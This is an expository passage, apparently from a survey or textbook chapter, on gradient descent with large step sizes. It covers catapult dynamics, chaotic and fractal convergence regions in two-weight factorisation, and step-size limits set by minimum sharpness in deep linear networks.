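Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity*, had already proved convergence for step sizes well above the classical limit. Their theorem covers almost every start if

η ≤ min{1/3, 4/(S + 4)}.

For gradient descent started from (3, 0.5), this guarantee allows step sizes up to about 0.302, so it covers the run with η = 0.3 in the table but not the one with η = 0.4. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at that point is about 9.44. With this value as the smoothness constant, the classical condition would allow only step sizes below 0.212.

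For a given step size, the starting points that satisfy Wang and colleagues' condition form a disc inside Liang and Montúfar's ellipse. The disc fills about 90% of the ellipse at η = 0.1 and about 71% at η = 0.3. For step sizes between 1/3 and 1, Wang and colleagues' theorem does not apply, although the convergence region is still large. For starts with a large S, however, both limits on the step size are close to 4/S. Wang and colleagues had observed in simulations that their bound was nearly tight for starts away from the origin.

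Their second theorem limits the imbalance of the result. Under the same conditions, gradient descent converges to a minimum with x² + y² ≤ 2/η, and therefore with

(x − y)² ≤ 2/η − 2.

The first inequality is just the stability condition. The difficult part was proving that gradient descent converges at all, since the usual argument requires the loss to fall at every step, and here it can rise. Wang and colleagues divide the run into two phases. In the first, x² + y² tends to decrease, either at every step or at every other step, until the iterates come close to a more balanced minimum. In the second, the iterates converge to that minimum.

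The effect can be much stronger than the bound requires. In one simulation, Wang and colleagues used two ten-entry vectors with starting lengths of 18 and 0.09 and a target of 1. With η ≈ 0.0122, the largest step size their theorem allows, the distance between the vectors fell from about 18.0 to 0.015. A small step size would have left the difference in length almost unchanged.

### Step sizes of 1 and above

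On the line x = y, the update is x → x − η(x³ − x), the same as for Hofmann's function ¼(x² − 1)². The cycles and chaotic motion that he found for η > 1 therefore also occur with two weights. At η = 1.1, both weights alternate together in his cycle of period two. Nearby iterates with unequal weights approach this cycle because, by the imbalance rule, their imbalance shrinks by about a fifth every two steps. Chen and Bruna proved that gradient descent on two-weight products converges to a cycle of period two, assuming that the weights stay positive. The weights then keep oscillating forever but become perfectly balanced.

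At η = 1, the threshold equals the sharpness of the flattest minima. MacDonald and Vidal proved that convergence is slow in this case. The distance to the minimum shrinks in proportion to 1/√t after t steps. On the line x = y, if each weight is a small distance u from 1, two steps change u to about u − 16u³, so u is close to 1/(4√t) after many steps. Each weight is about 0.025 away from 1 after 100 steps and about 0.0025 away after 10,000. *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization* (2026) uses a single family of nested regions to analyze step sizes both below and above the critical value.

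### The catapult

A loss that first shoots up and then falls to zero at a flatter minimum was already known from larger networks. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, named this the catapult effect and explained it with a network of two linear layers and n hidden units. The network has weight vectors u and v and produces the output f = u·v/√n for the input 1. The correct answer is 0, so the loss is ½f². With λ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/n as the measure of curvature, the exact updates are

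f → (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n)f,
λ → λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4).

For n = 1, these are the updates of the two-weight problem with target 0 instead of 1. As long as ηλ is below 4, the curvature falls at every step where f is not zero. With target 1, the update of x² + y² has an extra term, −4ηe, which alternates in sign when the error does. That is why x² + y² rose from 8.42 to 10.06 at step 2 of the run and then fell to 5.39.

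Lewkowycz and colleagues distinguish three ranges of step size by the initial curvature λ₀:

- Below 2/λ₀, in the lazy phase, a wide network behaves like a model that is linear in its weights. The curvature stays nearly constant and the loss falls steadily.
- Between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, in the catapult phase, the output grows by a roughly constant factor per step while the curvature barely moves. After a number of steps proportional to log n, f² is comparable to n. The curvature then drops, and once it is below 2/η the loss converges to zero.
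- Above 4/λ₀, the loss diverges.

For the start (3, 0.5), λ₀ is 9.25 and the boundaries are 0.216 and 0.432. The run with η = 0.2 falls in the lazy phase and the runs with 0.25, 0.3 and 0.4 fall in the catapult phase, which matches how the loss behaved. The true limit, 0.443, is slightly above 0.432 because the target is 1. For a target of 0, Liang and Montúfar's formula gives exactly 4/λ₀. Lewkowycz and colleagues derived this boundary for wide networks, and the later theorem confirms it for every width.

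In the two-weight problem, the rise of the loss and the drop in curvature overlap, because with n = 1 the error soon grows enough to affect the curvature. In a wide network, the loss has to grow roughly n-fold before this happens. Wang and colleagues contrasted this with their own setting, where they reported no such explosion of the loss. The difference is one of degree, since at η = 0.3, within their guarantee, the loss in the run from (3, 0.5) still rises to 16 times its initial value. *Good regularity creates large learning rate implicit biases* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which shares three authors with the earlier work, describes the catapult as the early phase of balancing. It attributes both effects, and the edge of stability, to large steps tending to drive the weights toward flatter regions.

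The effects of a large step size also depend on how fast the loss grows away from its minima. The 2023 paper compares losses that have the same hyperbola of minima but grow at different rates away from it. When the loss grows very steeply, a run from (0.15, 10) shows neither a catapult nor balancing, even with a step size above the classical limit. The paper proves that the final sharpness for such losses is at most 1/η, half the stability threshold.

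Lewkowycz and colleagues tested their three phases on nonlinear networks with squared error, using mini-batch training in most cases. They measured λ as the largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel, a matrix of inner products between the gradients of the network's outputs. In the two-weight problem, λ equals x² + y². For a network with three hidden layers on images of handwritten digits, and for a much larger one on colour photographs, λ stayed constant early in training when η was below 2/λ₀. When η was above 2/λ₀, λ fell below 2/η and the loss spiked for fewer than ten steps. But networks with ReLU activations trained at step sizes up to about 12/λ₀, three times the upper limit of the linear model, and Lewkowycz and colleagues did not establish why.

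They also found that accuracy on new images after a fixed number of training steps was always best in the catapult phase. This comparison favours large steps, because small ones leave the weights closer to their starting values. When they instead kept the product of step size and number of steps equal and lowered the step size at the end, the large network still did best at step sizes above 2/λ₀. For a smaller convolutional network, accuracy was about the same at all step sizes up to the maximum and did not correlate with the curvature.

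## Starting points near the limit of convergence

For the loss ½(xy − 1)² with step size η = 0.4, gradient descent converges from almost every start inside an ellipse and diverges from almost every start outside it. On the line y = 0.5, the ellipse ends at x ≈ 3.159. The starts in the table below lie just inside it. Stability alone would allow any final sharpness from 2, the lowest at any minimum, to the threshold 2/η = 5.

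| Starting x (with y = 0.5) | Final sharpness |
|---|---|
| 3.10 | 2.5 |
| 3.11 | 2.4 |
| 3.12 | 2.2 |
| 3.13 | 2.1 |
| 3.14 | 2.7 |
| 3.15 | 3.9 |

The final sharpness gradually decreases up to x = 3.13 and then rises to 3.9. The values still don't form a smooth curve on a finer grid. Starting from x = 3.145, the weights end at a sharpness of 2.0, lower than from either neighbouring starting point in the table. Liang and Montúfar proved that this variation continues at every scale as the starting point approaches the limit of convergence.

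### How small differences grow

Two numbers describe the state of a run, up to exchanging the weights or changing both their signs. One is the scaled error z = ηe, where e = xy − 1. The other is the margin

m = 4 − η(x² + y²) + η²e,

which is positive inside the ellipse and zero on it. One step of gradient descent changes them to

z → z(z² − 3 + m),
m → m(1 + ηz + z²).

On the ellipse, m stays at zero, so the first rule becomes z → z³ − 3z, with z between −2 and 2. If z = 2 cos φ, the next value is 2 cos 3φ. Each step therefore triples the angle φ and any small difference between two angles. A difference of one millionth grows to order one in about 13 steps.

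Just inside the ellipse, z follows almost the same rule at first, while m tends to grow. From the start at x = 3.15, z takes the values 0.23, −0.67, 1.70, −0.16, 0.45, −1.19, 1.65 and 0.17, and m rises from 0.023 to 1.6. When z is small, each step multiplies it by about m − 3, so z can shrink to zero once m is above 2. The weights then settle at a minimum with sharpness (4 − m)/η. A single step at η = 0.4 can multiply m by 0.96 to 5.8, depending on z, so a small change in the starting point can lead to a very different final m.

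The rule z → z³ − 3z sends each of the intervals from −2 to −1, from −1 to 1 and from 1 to 2 onto the whole range from −2 to 2, like a strip of dough stretched to three times its length and folded twice to fit back into its original length. Liang and Montúfar showed that the same happens to a whole region around the ellipse, whose image under the gradient descent map covers the region three times. Every state on the ellipse, near it or outside it has exactly three predecessors: one with z at or below −1, one with z between −1 and 1, and one with z at or above 1.

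### What every neighbourhood of the edge contains

Liang and Montúfar proved that gradient descent with any step size η < 1 can reach minima in every interval of sharpness values between 2 and 2/η from starts arbitrarily close to any point on the ellipse. For each interval, the starts that lead there occupy a positive area in every disc around the point. A random start in the disc therefore has some chance of ending in each interval, but the theorem does not imply that these chances are equal. Most of the starts tried above ended well below the midpoint of the permitted range.

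The disc also contains exceptional starting points whose total area is zero. Some lead to the saddle at zero, and others to unstable minima, which can be arbitrarily sharp. The iterates reach an unstable minimum by landing on it exactly after finitely many steps. If the minimum's sharpness is above 4/η, the starting point must lie just outside the ellipse, because iterates cannot cross the ellipse. Rounding errors would normally push the iterates off such paths, so the result about positive areas matters more in practice.

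The proof traces gradient descent backwards from any chosen destination state, repeatedly taking the predecessor with z at or below −1. These predecessors always approach the point of the ellipse on the line x = −y, which is (2, −2) for η = 0.4. The states that lead to this point after k steps are evenly spaced in the angle φ and become dense along the ellipse as k grows. Every disc on the edge therefore contains a starting point from which the iterates pass close to (2, −2) and then continue to the chosen destination. If the destination is a small patch around a stable minimum, the corresponding starting points also form a patch of positive area.

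### Entropy of at least log 3

Topological entropy measures how quickly the number of distinguishable runs grows with their length. Two runs are distinguishable if they are more than a small distance ε apart at some point during the first N steps. The entropy is the exponential growth rate, as N increases, of the largest number of starting points whose runs are all distinguishable from one another, in the limit of small ε. If every step brought all points closer together, this number would stop growing on a bounded region and the entropy would be zero.

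On the ellipse, the count grows at least as fast as 3ᴺ, so the entropy of gradient descent is at least log 3 for every η < 1. Predicting one more step there requires knowing the starting weights about three times as precisely, so each additional decimal digit extends the prediction by only about two steps. Liang and Montúfar also proved that gradient descent has cycles of every length.

Both proofs rely on motion on the ellipse itself, a curve with zero area. From almost every starting point inside the ellipse, the chaotic motion is temporary and the iterates converge. But in the chaotic motion that Hofmann found at larger step sizes, the iterates never settle. *From Stability to Chaos* (Chen, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2024) derives a similar sequence for quadratic regression, also from a cubic map. As the step size grows, training passes through monotonic, catapult, periodic, chaotic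 and divergent phases.

### A penalty on the size of the weights

Practitioners often add a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector to the loss. With penalty strength ρ, the two-weight loss becomes

½(xy − 1)² + ½ρ(x² + y²).

For ρ below 1, the only global minima are the two balanced points x = y = ±√(1 − ρ). The penalty thus removes the sharp minima but makes the edge of the convergence region much more complicated.

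The case with target 0 instead of 1 shows the source of the complication. Without a penalty, every point on the x-axis is a minimum, but distant ones are unstable, and almost all starts near them diverge. With a penalty, gradient descent started on the axis multiplies x by 1 − ηρ at each step and converges to the minimum at zero from any distance. If y is slightly off zero, it grows while x is large, but x shrinks too. When y starts small enough, x becomes too small to make y grow before y has grown much. The convergence region therefore has an infinitely long spike around the x-axis that narrows with distance. Liang and Montúfar proved that almost every start with |xy| below a·exp(−b(x² + y²)) converges, for some positive constants a and b.

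The threefold map then reproduces the spike at ever smaller scales, because the predecessors of a spike are also spikes. For other targets, Liang and Montúfar saw the same shapes in simulations but did not prove that the region is unbounded. The spikes are almost too thin to see when ρ is close to zero, and they widen as ρ increases.

For a range of penalties, Liang and Montúfar also proved that the edge, plotted as xy against x² + y², is a union of three copies of itself. This property alone does not make a curve fractal, because the copies may be distorted and even a straight line segment is a union of three smaller segments. The evidence for a fractional dimension is numerical. The box-counting dimension describes how the number of boxes needed to cover a shape grows as the boxes shrink, and is 1 for a smooth curve and 2 for a filled area. For target 0.5, ρ = 0.2 and η = 1, they estimated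 it at 1.249 from a grid of 2,000 by 2,000 starts.

An edge with dimension above 1 makes it harder to predict whether gradient descent converges from a given starting point. If the starting point is known to within a distance ε, the fraction of starting points with an uncertain outcome shrinks roughly like ε to the power 2 − 1.249 = 0.751. Ten times more precision then reduces the uncertain fraction by a factor of about 5.6, compared with 10 for a smooth edge, so the loss of predictability in this example is moderate.

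The penalty also leaves only two possible destinations. The difference x − y shrinks to zero, and the sum changes according to

x + y → (1 − ηρ − ηe)(x + y).

The sum changes sign at each step where ηe exceeds 1 − ηρ. Gradient descent converges to the nearer of the two minima if the number of sign changes is even, and to the farther one if it is odd. If x and y are vectors, the minima can form a sphere, but gradient descent still converges to either its nearest or its farthest point. Infinitely many points on the edge of the convergence region have starting points arbitrarily close to them that lead to the nearest minimum and others that lead to the farthest.

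Smaller steps make it predictable which minimum gradient descent reaches. For ρ = 0.2 and a start at (3, 0.5), Liang and Montúfar's bounds guarantee convergence for step sizes below about 0.424, apart from exceptional starts. For step sizes below about 0.212, they also guarantee that the limit is the nearer minimum.

### From two weights to networks

The theorems also hold for products of two matrices if the columns of the starting matrices satisfy certain orthogonality conditions. Gradient descent preserves these conditions, and each pair of matching columns then behaves like a separate scalar problem. For other starting matrices, Liang and Montúfar report only simulations. With two 5 × 4 matrices, the edge was irregular even without a penalty, and the final size of the weights was again unpredictable near it. With three 2 × 2 matrices, the edge looked fractal without a penalty.

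For networks with polynomial activations and a polynomial loss, they proved part of the folding mechanism. For all but finitely many step sizes, the weight space splits into pieces after a set of measure zero is removed. On each piece, the gradient descent map covers its image evenly, so every point in the image comes from the same number of points in that piece. Chaos would also require a region that contains the edge of a basin of attraction and whose image covers the region itself. They did not prove that these networks have such a region. The result does not apply to ReLU networks, because ReLU is not a polynomial.

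Liang and Montúfar's evidence for ReLU networks comes from training on 50 CIFAR-10 photographs, 25 from each of two classes. The network had three layers of weights, with 100 neurons in each of its two hidden layers. They drew one random start and reused it at many step sizes, training with squared error on all the images for up to 5,000 steps.

At smaller step sizes, the final sharpness followed a smooth curve close to 2/η, as expected from the edge of stability. At larger ones, it scattered over almost the whole range below 2/η, and nearly equal step sizes gave very different results. The length of the final weight vector also changed from smooth to scattered. Runs with cross-entropy loss, a common loss for classification, also had a predictable and an unpredictable range of step sizes, as did runs with momentum, in which each update includes part of the previous one.

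A second experiment used a smaller network, with 25 neurons in each hidden layer, a fixed η of 0.05 and an added penalty. Its 90,000 starting points lay on a grid in a randomly oriented plane. The points that led to a global minimum, to a worse solution or to divergence formed intricate, fractal-looking patterns, and the final sharpness varied widely below 2/η. Similar patterns appeared without the penalty. However, the weight vectors at all these starting points had lengths between about 36 and 48, and a common random initialisation would give a network of this size a length of about 10. The experiment therefore does not establish how often ordinary training begins near a boundary between these outcomes.

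Fractal edges also appear when the start is fixed and the training settings vary. *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2024) maps which settings, such as separate step sizes for two layers, made small networks train successfully. The border between success and failure showed fractal detail over more than ten orders of magnitude in every configuration tested, including a deep linear network and training on a single example. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), a study of such borders in transformers, lists the estimated fractal dimensions from Sohl-Dickstein's experiments as 1.17 to 1.98.

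These are observations without a proof, but they may have a simple cause. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) studies gradient descent on losses with an added wavy perturbation. The border changed from smooth to fractal when the perturbation became rough enough to make the loss non-convex.

### Whether larger steps select flatter minima

Wang and colleagues concluded from their balancing theorems that larger steps balance the weights better. Running gradient descent from (3, 0.5) on the unpenalized loss tests this conclusion near the critical step size, which is about 0.443 for this starting point.

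| Step size η | Threshold 2/η | Final sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| 0.41 | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| 0.42 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.43 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| 0.44 | 4.5 | 2.0 |

Raising η from 0.42 to 0.43 leads to a sharper, less balanced minimum. At η = 0.42, the iterates happen to pass close to the saddle at zero, where the difference between the weights shrinks almost to zero, and then move towards a balanced minimum. At η = 0.43, they miss the saddle.

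The runs do not contradict Wang and colleagues' theorem, which only limits the final imbalance and does not cover step sizes this large. They also proved that when gradient descent starts close to a sufficiently unbalanced minimum, the largest step size the theorem allows reduces (x − y)² to less than 2 plus half its initial value.

Liang and Montúfar write that near-critical step sizes leave no simple bias towards flat or balanced minima. This is correct if a bias means a rule that predicts which stable minimum gradient descent selects. A weaker tendency towards flatter minima remains at these step sizes, since almost every start close to an unstable minimum inside the ellipse still leads to a flatter one. All five runs in the table also end at a sharpness far below 8.98, the value that gradient flow reaches from the same start. Large steps thus favour flatter minima than very small steps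 do here, but increasing an already large step can lead to a sharper minimum.

In larger networks, big steps can lead to very flat minima. *Flatland* reports that methods that automatically find large step sizes during training can push networks into extremely flat regions. This is compatible with the CIFAR-10 runs, where some of the scattered values were far below 2/η.

Theorems with tighter predictions of the final sharpness apply only to restricted sets of starting points. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied a product of four weights that start as two equal pairs. They proved that, for small enough η, gradient descent from a certain region of starting points ends with a sharpness less than 20η/3 below the threshold 2/η. According to Kreisler and colleagues, the proof requires step sizes below 10⁻¹².

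Kreisler and colleagues obtained a looser prediction for larger steps and products of more than two weights. It applies once the sharpness at the end of the flow has fallen slightly below 2/η and the loss is already small. When training started at a high loss, they observed final sharpness values well below 2/η. Zhu and colleagues found in simulations that the outcomes form a fractal pattern across the full set of starting points, which they give as the reason their theorem covers only a local region.

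## Deep linear networks and the step size each solution allows

A deep linear network with L layers computes x → W_L⋯W₂W₁x. The smallest example is the product of two weights. A single matrix could represent the same functions, but the extra layers change the shape of the loss and therefore the step sizes at which gradient descent can converge.

### Rescaling the layers

Multiplying each layer W_j by a number α_j leaves the product of the layers, and hence the output for every input, unchanged if the L numbers multiply to 1. Nar and Sastry point out that this rescaling preserves any loss that depends only on the product of the layers. Every minimum therefore belongs to an infinite family of minima that compute the same function, and none of them is isolated.

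Suppose a network has three layers, each a single number, and their product should be 8. The weights (2, 2, 2), (4, 4, 0.5) and (100, 0.1, 0.8) all fit exactly, and the minima form a surface in three-dimensional space. Matrix layers allow even more freedom, because one layer can apply any invertible matrix and the next can undo it. In a network of L square layers of equal size, a fraction 1 − 1/L of the directions at a minimum lead along the set of minima, which is nine out of ten directions when there are ten layers.

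### The limit for a chain of single weights

Let the correct answer for each input xᵢ be λxᵢ, and let s be the average of xᵢ² over the N training examples. With e = w_L⋯w₁ − λ for the error of the product, the loss

(1/2N) Σᵢ (w_L⋯w₁xᵢ − λxᵢ)²

equals ½se². One step of gradient descent changes each weight by −ηse times the product of all the other weights:

w_j → w_j − ηse ∏_{k≠j} w_k.

Multiplying the L updated weights together gives the new product. Collecting the terms that contain e only once gives

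e → (1 − ηs Σ_j ∏_{k≠j} w_k²) e + terms in e² and higher powers.

Near a minimum the higher powers are negligible. The error stays small only if the multiplier is at least −1, which means

η ≤ 2 / (s Σ_j ∏_{k≠j} w_k²).

Nar and Sastry derived this limit in their earlier 2018 paper. For two weights and s = 1 the sum is x² + y², the sharpness found above for the hyperbola of minima. Mulayoff and Michaeli (2020), in *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks*, reached the same result from the Hessian. At a minimum, its entry in row j and column k is sλ²/(w_jw_k). Such a matrix has a single positive eigenvalue,

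sλ² Σ_j 1/w_j²,

which is the sharpness. (Their loss omits the factor ½, which doubles every sharpness and halves every step-size limit. The values here include the factor.) The smallest weight contributes most to the sum, because the product of the others, which multiplies any change in it, is the largest.

For the target 8 and s = 1, the weights (2, 2, 2) have pairwise products of 4, so the sharpness is 3 · 4² = 48 and the limit on η is 2/48, about 0.042. For (4, 4, 0.5), the products are 16, 2 and 2, so the sharpness is 256 + 4 + 4 = 264 and the limit is about 0.0076. The two networks compute the same function, but the first allows a step size 5.5 times as large. Shrinking one weight further while enlarging the others moves the limit towards zero, so some minima are unstable at any fixed step size.

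### The version with matrices

For matrices, Nar and Sastry assume white data, meaning that the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ over the training inputs is the identity matrix. The components of the input are then uncorrelated and all have the same mean square. The network has to match a target matrix R. For an error E = W_L⋯W₁ − R, one step near a solution gives, up to higher powers of E,

E → E − η Σ_j A_jA_jᵀ E B_jᵀB_j,

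where B_j is the product of the layers before layer j and A_j the product of the layers after it. The solution is unstable if the sum, as a linear map acting on E, has an eigenvalue above 2/η.

To bound the largest eigenvalue from below, Nar and Sastry insert one particular error. The largest singular value of a matrix is the greatest factor by which it stretches any vector. Let v be the input direction of length 1 that the product of the layers stretches most, and u the output direction to which the product sends it. These are the singular vectors for the largest singular value. Let p_j be the length of B_jv, the signal that arrives at layer j, and q_j the length of A_jᵀu, which measures how strongly the later layers pass a signal on to u. The error E = uvᵀ then yields the condition

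η ≤ 2 / Σ_j p_j²q_j².

If each layer is a single number, p_jq_j is the absolute value of the product of all the weights except w_j, and the condition reduces to the earlier one.

With matrices, an error other than uvᵀ can be the most unstable one. For example, the layers W₁ = diag(2, 5) and W₂ = diag(2, 0.2) exactly fit the target diag(4, 1), the matrix with 4 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each layer multiplies the direction with singular value 4 by 2, so Nar and Sastry's sum is 2² + 2² = 8, which allows step sizes up to 0.25. But an error that sends the second input to the first output has eigenvalue 5² + 2² = 29, so the solution is unstable for η above 0.069.

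*Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Kamber and Parhi, 2025) gives an exact formula for the sharpness at every minimum that fits the target. Mulayoff and Michaeli had considered such a formula intractable. The sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the map above, which Kamber and Parhi write as a single large matrix. For two layers, it is the sum of the squares of the layers' largest singular values, which gives the 29 in the example.

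One experiment tested the threshold on a product of three matrices fitted to a random 10 × 20 matrix. Gradient descent started within 10⁻¹² of a minimum, displaced along the steepest direction. It converged when the step size η was below 2 divided by the computed sharpness. Above that threshold, the iterates left the minimum and the loss rose sharply, after which they settled at another minimum unless η was very large.

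### The largest step size that any minimum allows

Some minima allow only tiny steps, but no minimum allows arbitrarily large ones. For single weights this follows from the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. The L terms 1/w_j² have the product 1/λ², so their average is at least |λ|^(−2/L), and with s = 1 the sharpness is at least

L|λ|^(2−2/L).

It equals this value only when all the weights have the same absolute value. With three layers and a target of 8, there are four such minima: (2, 2, 2) and the three versions with two minus signs.

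The argument carries over to matrices. Let ρ be the largest singular value of the target. The signal that starts as v has length p_{j+1} after layer j, and its final length is ρ, so p_{j+1}q_j is at least ρ. Each term p_jq_j is therefore at least ρp_j/p_{j+1}. The L ratios p_j/p_{j+1} multiply to 1/ρ, and the same inequality shows that gradient descent can converge to a global minimum from a random start only if

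η ≤ 2/(Lρ^(2−2/L)).

This limit depends only on the depth and the target. Mulayoff and Michaeli proved that it is exact for white data if no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output. The flattest minima then have sharpness Lρ^(2−2/L).

The next table gives the cut-off for several depths and three values of ρ.

| Layers | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
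| 2 | 10 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 14.4 | 0.67 | 0.042 |
| 4 | 15.8 | 0.5 | 0.022 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 0.2 | 0.0047 |
| 30 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.0012 |

With one layer, the problem is ordinary least squares, and the step-size limit depends only on the inputs. With more layers, it also depends on the target. Mulayoff and Michaeli conclude that deeper networks need smaller steps. This holds at every depth if ρ is above ½. For smaller ρ, the step-size limit rises with depth until L is roughly 2 ln(1/ρ), then falls. In very deep networks, the least sharpness is close to Lρ², so doubling the depth roughly halves the step-size limit.

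At the flattest minima, every layer stretches the dominant signal v by the same factor, ρ^(1/L). Mulayoff and Michaeli also proved that the first k layers stretch no other signal of length 1 beyond √L · ρ^(k/L). But the layers need not share the smaller singular values equally. Kamber and Parhi give an example in which the target is diag(11, 2, 1) and the layers are diag(√11, 3, 1) and diag(√11, 2/3, 1). The layers' second entries, 3 and 2/3, are far from equal, but the sharpness is 22, the lowest possible. So the flattest minima of a matrix problem include unbalanced ones, while those for single weights are always balanced.

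People often compare two minima by plotting the loss along the straight line between them, but this can hide these differences. Mulayoff and Michaeli showed that for two weights, the curvature along this line is the same at both minima. Between (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), for example, it is about 0.80 at each end, although the sharpness is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1).

### Reading the limit in reverse

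Solving the condition for the singular value turns it into a statement about the result of training. If gradient descent with step size η has converged to a minimum from a random start, then almost surely the largest singular value of the learned matrix is at most

(2/(Lη))^(L/(2L−2)).

With three layers and η = 0.1, this is about 4.1, so the learned function stretches the difference between two inputs by a factor of at most 4.1. Nar and Sastry suggest that the connection between the step size and this factor may help explain why trained networks predict well on new data, since other work had related the same factor to errors on new data.

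In deep linear networks, however, the step size selects among ways of splitting one function between the layers, and a large step does not steer training towards a gentler function. Kawaguchi proved in 2016 that all local minima of these networks under squared error are global. With white data, all global minima also compute the same matrix if the hidden layers are wide enough to represent the target. For a target with ρ = 8, three layers and η = 0.1, gradient descent fails to converge to a minimum rather than finding a substitute with a singular value of 4.1.

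### On either side of the cut-off

Nar and Sastry's proof shows only that a solution that violates the condition is unstable. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar wanted to apply the earlier almost-every-start argument to all the minima at once. They showed that each positive eigenvalue of the Hessian grows without limit far from the origin along the set of minima, so its lowest value on the set is above zero. There is therefore a critical step size above which every minimum is unstable and almost no start leads to one.

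Their theorem assumes that a matrix computed from the data has positive, distinct singular values. For white data, this matrix is the target itself. Their proof uses a step size η so large that every positive eigenvalue exceeds 2/η at every minimum. The argument needs only one such eigenvalue at each minimum, so with white data and wide enough hidden layers, convergence from almost every start is already impossible at step sizes just above 2/(Lρ^(2−2/L)).

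When the step size is below the cut-off, some minima are stable, but gradient descent may not reach them. Suppose gradient descent on the loss ½(w₁w₂w₃ − 8)² starts at (4, 4, 0.51), close to the sharp minimum. With η = 0.01, this minimum is unstable because its sharpness of 264 is above the threshold of 200. The loss climbs from 0.013 to about 50, and the weights then settle near (3.28, 3.28, 0.74), where the sharpness is about 127. With η = 0.03, the minimum at (2, 2, 2) is stable, with a sharpness of 48 against a threshold of 67, but from the same start the loss exceeds 50,000 after four steps and the iterates diverge.

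The condition is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Gradient descent can also end up oscillating around an unstable minimum while another minimum is stable, as with Nar and Sastry's polynomial. Nar and Sastry found that, for certain targets, gradient descent does converge at step sizes up to half the cut-off if every layer starts as the identity matrix.

Nguegnang, Rauhut and Terstiege (2021), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks*, give sufficient conditions for much more general starts. Their proof compares gradient descent with gradient flow, which keeps the differences

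W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} − W_jW_jᵀ

constant. These matrices are the counterpart of the imbalance x² − y² of two weights. Gradient descent changes them at each step, but if the steps are small enough for the given start, the changes remain bounded. This keeps the weights from growing without limit, and the iterates converge to a critical point.

With two layers, gradient descent converges to a global minimum from almost every starting point. With three or more, Nguegnang and colleagues proved only that the product of the weight matrices converges to the best approximation to the data among matrices of some rank k. Their theorem doesn't determine k, and if k is too low, the limit is a saddle point. Their proof method can't rule this out because some saddles of deeper networks have no direction of negative curvature. Their conditions on the step size are also stricter than necessary, since gradient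 descent converged at larger step sizes in their experiments.

### Inputs that are not white

Real inputs are usually correlated and vary more in some directions than in others. Marion and Chizat (2024), in *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima*, bounded the least sharpness for any inputs, for networks with a single output. The target is then a vector w*, the shortest one that solves the regression problem. Let a be the mean square of the inputs along the direction of w*, and Λ the largest mean square along any direction. The least sharpness S_min satisfies

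La‖w*‖^(2−2/L) ≤ S_min ≤ ‖w*‖^(2−2/L) √((2L−1)Λ² + (L−1)²a²).

Marion and Chizat's loss also lacks the factor ½, so both bounds are twice as large in their paper. For white data, a and Λ are 1, the square root is L, and both bounds match the earlier formula. For ten layers, a = 1, Λ = 1.5 and ‖w*‖ = 1, the bounds are 10 and about 11.1. If the inputs vary much more in one direction, with Λ = 10, the upper bound rises to about 44.5 and the earlier formula gives only a rough cut-off. The relative gap between the bounds closes as the depth grows.

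They compared the predicted cut-off with training runs at several depths, using 50 examples with five input components each. They scaled the target to length 1 and started the layers near the identity. At each depth, training succeeded below a step size that matched the prediction and failed above it. In their convention the prediction is 1/(La), about 0.1 for ten layers when a is close to 1. The prediction can be slightly too high because it uses only the lower bound on the sharpness. In this experiment the upper and lower bounds were close, because the inputs came from a distribution with equal spread in all directions. The results therefore confirm the dependence on depth but are a weaker test of the prediction for strongly uneven data.

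A separate experiment with ten layers varied the size of the random starting weights. The critical step size hardly depended on this size, and many successful runs began at a sharpness well above the threshold. This comparison leaves out the runs that diverged, which became frequent when the starting weights were large.

### Splitting the target between parallel paths

Depth and singular values do not determine the cut-off for every linear architecture. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, study networks that add up the outputs of H separate chains of L layers. Each chain can carry a part of the target. If one chain carries a singular value σ alone, the sharpness is at least Lσ^(2−2/L). If all H chains carry equal shares, the least sharpness is lower by the factor

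H^(2/L−1).

For two chains of three layers with the target 8, the lowest sharpness is about 38 instead of 48, and the step-size cut-off rises from 0.042 to 0.053. With two layers per chain the factor is 1, so splitting does not lower the sharpness. The theorem covers minima at which the layers of each chain share its scale equally and align with the singular vectors of the target.

With very small steps, training moves away from the equal split. A chain that starts slightly ahead grows faster than the others and ends up carrying nearly all of the signal. This advantage increases with depth. Kim and Lee trained two chains of 20 layers with the target 1, where the single-chain solution has sharpness 20 and is stable for η < 0.1. With larger steps, one chain still took over at first. Once the sharpness exceeded 2/η, the error began to oscillate, and the oscillation moved part of the signal to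 the other chain until the sharpness fell to that threshold. An equal split has a sharpness of about 10.7 and is stable up to η ≈ 0.19. They saw the same change from one dominant path to two nearly equal ones in small networks with the nonlinear activation tanh, although these typically needed slightly larger steps than the linear theory predicts.

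## Starting weights in deep linear networks

The step size rules out minima that are too sharp, but usually many stable ones remain. Which one gradient descent reaches depends largely on how similar in scale the layers' starting weights are.

A chain of L single weights with target λ shows why. Gradient flow keeps the differences w_j² − w_k² constant, as it does the imbalance of two weights. With e for the error of the product, a small step of gradient descent changes them only slightly:

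w_j² − w_k² → (1 − η²e² ∏_{i≠j,k} w_i²)(w_j² − w_k²).

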